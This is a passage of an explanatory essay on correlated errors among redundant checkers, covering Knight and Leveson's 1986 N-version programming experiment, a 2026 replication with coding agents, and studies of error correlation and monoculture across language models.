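| Correlation between misses | Share of faults that both miss | Missed out of 1,000 faults |
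|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 10% × 10% = 1% | 10 |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 19 |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 55 |
| 1 (fully correlated) | 10% | 100 |

If two reviewers' errors are fully correlated, the second catches nothing the first missed, although two approvals look more reassuring than one. Even a correlation of 0.1 nearly doubles the number of faults that both miss, compared with reviewers whose errors are independent.

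At least 15 reviews missed the Coldcard's flaw, which suggests that real reviewing can be far from the case in the first row. If each review had an independent 50% chance of finding the flaw, all of them would miss it at most once in about 33,000 cases. Either each review had a very small chance of finding it, for example because the review did not cover the relevant code, or the reviewers made the same assumption.

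### Knight and Leveson's experiment

Software engineers tested a similar idea in the 1980s. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification, and the system runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. The method copies a successful approach from hardware design. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* points out that engineers generally accept that hardware parts wear out independently, but this does not imply that software mistakes are independent.

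Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, reported a direct test. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program that decided from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were not allowed to discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers accepted it. The researchers then ran all the programs on the same million random inputs and compared 241 results per input with those of a carefully checked reference program.

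Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst succeeded in 99% of the tests. But at least two programs failed together in 1,255 tests, whereas independent failures at the same individual rates would have produced only about 126 such tests. In two of the 1,255, eight programs failed. Two programs from different universities failed 2,297 and 936 times, and they failed together in 325 tests, when independence would have predicted about two.

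About half of the 45 faults involved at least two programs. Four students, for example, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but not with the programs' limited precision. Others forgot that three points on a straight line can form an angle of either 0 or 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson suggest that testing may remove unusual mistakes more easily than common misconceptions. Something similar could happen if a language model's users correct its obvious errors and leave the plausible ones.

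Algirdas Avizienis, a leading proponent of N-version programming at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and three of his former students attacked the experiment. They blamed the result on a casual development process, student programmers and too little testing. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs were at least as reliable as those in the UCLA experiments with published failure rates.

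The critics also cited a newer UCLA study in which identical faults were rare. Knight and Leveson replied that the study had not tested whether programs fail independently, and that different faults can make programs fail on the same input. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics had meanwhile tested 20 programs from four universities and also rejected the hypothesis that they fail independently.

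The reply is convincing about independence, because the critics had no measurements that contradicted it. Nobody had run a controlled comparison to show whether a stricter process would have reduced the overlap. One critic, Mark Joseph, had a better point about voting. He argued that a majority gives a wrong result only if its members make similar errors, since different wrong answers at least reveal a disagreement. Knight and Leveson objected that a system that gives no answer has also failed. Their objection depends on whether the system can stop safely. On Swedish railways, for example, signals turned red if two programs disagreed.

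The experiment also showed that redundancy helped considerably. According to the reply, a single program failed about 700 times per million tests on average, while groups of three failed about 40 times. Based on the individual failure rates, groups of three independent programs would have failed about once, so anyone who assumed independence would have underestimated the failure rate by a factor of about 40. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence in life-critical systems, because such systems must fail too rarely to test.

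### Combining language models

Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents instead of students. Each of 23 models tried to write the program in three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 attempts passed the 200 acceptance tests.

| | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
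| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Tests in which at least two failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Number expected if independent | about 126 | about 115 |
| Average failures per million, single program | about 700 | 387 |
| Average failures per million, groups of three | about 40 | 131 |

The agents' most common mistake was in finding the smallest circle that contains three points. Many of their programs instead calculated the circle through all three, which can be larger. For the points (0, 0), (4, 0) and (2, 1), the smallest circle has a radius of 2, but the circle through all three has a radius of 2.5. Agents from different companies made this mistake in different programming languages, and their programs often failed on exactly the same inputs.

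Ron and colleagues call their results the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful. The averages somewhat overstate the benefit. One program caused 10,469 of the roughly 18,600 failures, and without it a single program would have averaged about 173 failures, not far above the 131 for groups of three. Voting worked very well against one bad program but much less well against mistakes that many programs shared. The experiment also covers only one specification.

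Nogueira and colleagues tested voting on many more problems. Taking the majority result of five programs raised average reliability from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. That share was only 24% when all five programs came from the same model, so using different models helped. However, the most reliable pair achieved 97%, slightly less than its better member alone (98%). Many of the 12 models were small or already old, so the exact figures may not apply to the leading models of late 2026.

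Copies of one model add even less. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten agents that ran the same model had the forecasting power of about 1.4 independent forecasters. The usual formula for this is

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ),

where N is the number of forecasters and ρ is the correlation between their errors. With ρ = 0.68, ten agents count as 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.68) ≈ 1.4. A million agents would count as less than 1.5. The ten agents together were right 67.6% of the time, and one agent alone 70.2%.

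*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared models from different companies on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. Errors can be highly correlated even if the models share no flaw, because the study defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome. If two forecasters independently give every event a probability close to 50%, both will be too low whenever the event happens and too high whenever it does not, so their errors will rise and fall together. Some of the models may also have seen the answers to certain questions in their training data.

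In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) raise a broader objection to such measurements, arguing that models may fail together simply because some questions are hard. Suppose that half the questions are hard, and that two models answer all the easy questions and 60% of the hard ones correctly. Each model is right 80% of the time, so the expected rate of shared errors based on accuracy alone is 20% × 20% = 4%. But even if the models err independently on the hard questions, both will be wrong on half of 40% × 40%, or 8% of all questions. The objection carries particular weight because Raghavan co-wrote the 2021 paper on monoculture and Garg co-wrote Kim's study of correlated errors.

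When Jo and colleagues adjusted for question difficulty in the data that Kim's team had used, most of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative. However, they had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers. If all the models share a flaw, the questions it affects look hard, and adjusting for difficulty hides the flaw. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, which probably have much in common, they found almost no excess agreement. It appeared once they added models from other companies. They conclude that they cannot tell from the data which explanation is right.

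This ambiguity does not arise with a flawed key generator, because sound keys are all equally hard to guess and any excess of matches points to a fault. But an organisation that wants a second model to check the first needs to know how often both fail more than it needs to know why. It can give both models the same programs with known faults and count how many faults both miss. If the count is too high, the cause becomes important. A different model may help if the two share a flaw, but if the faults are just hard to find, the organisation needs a better way of looking for them.
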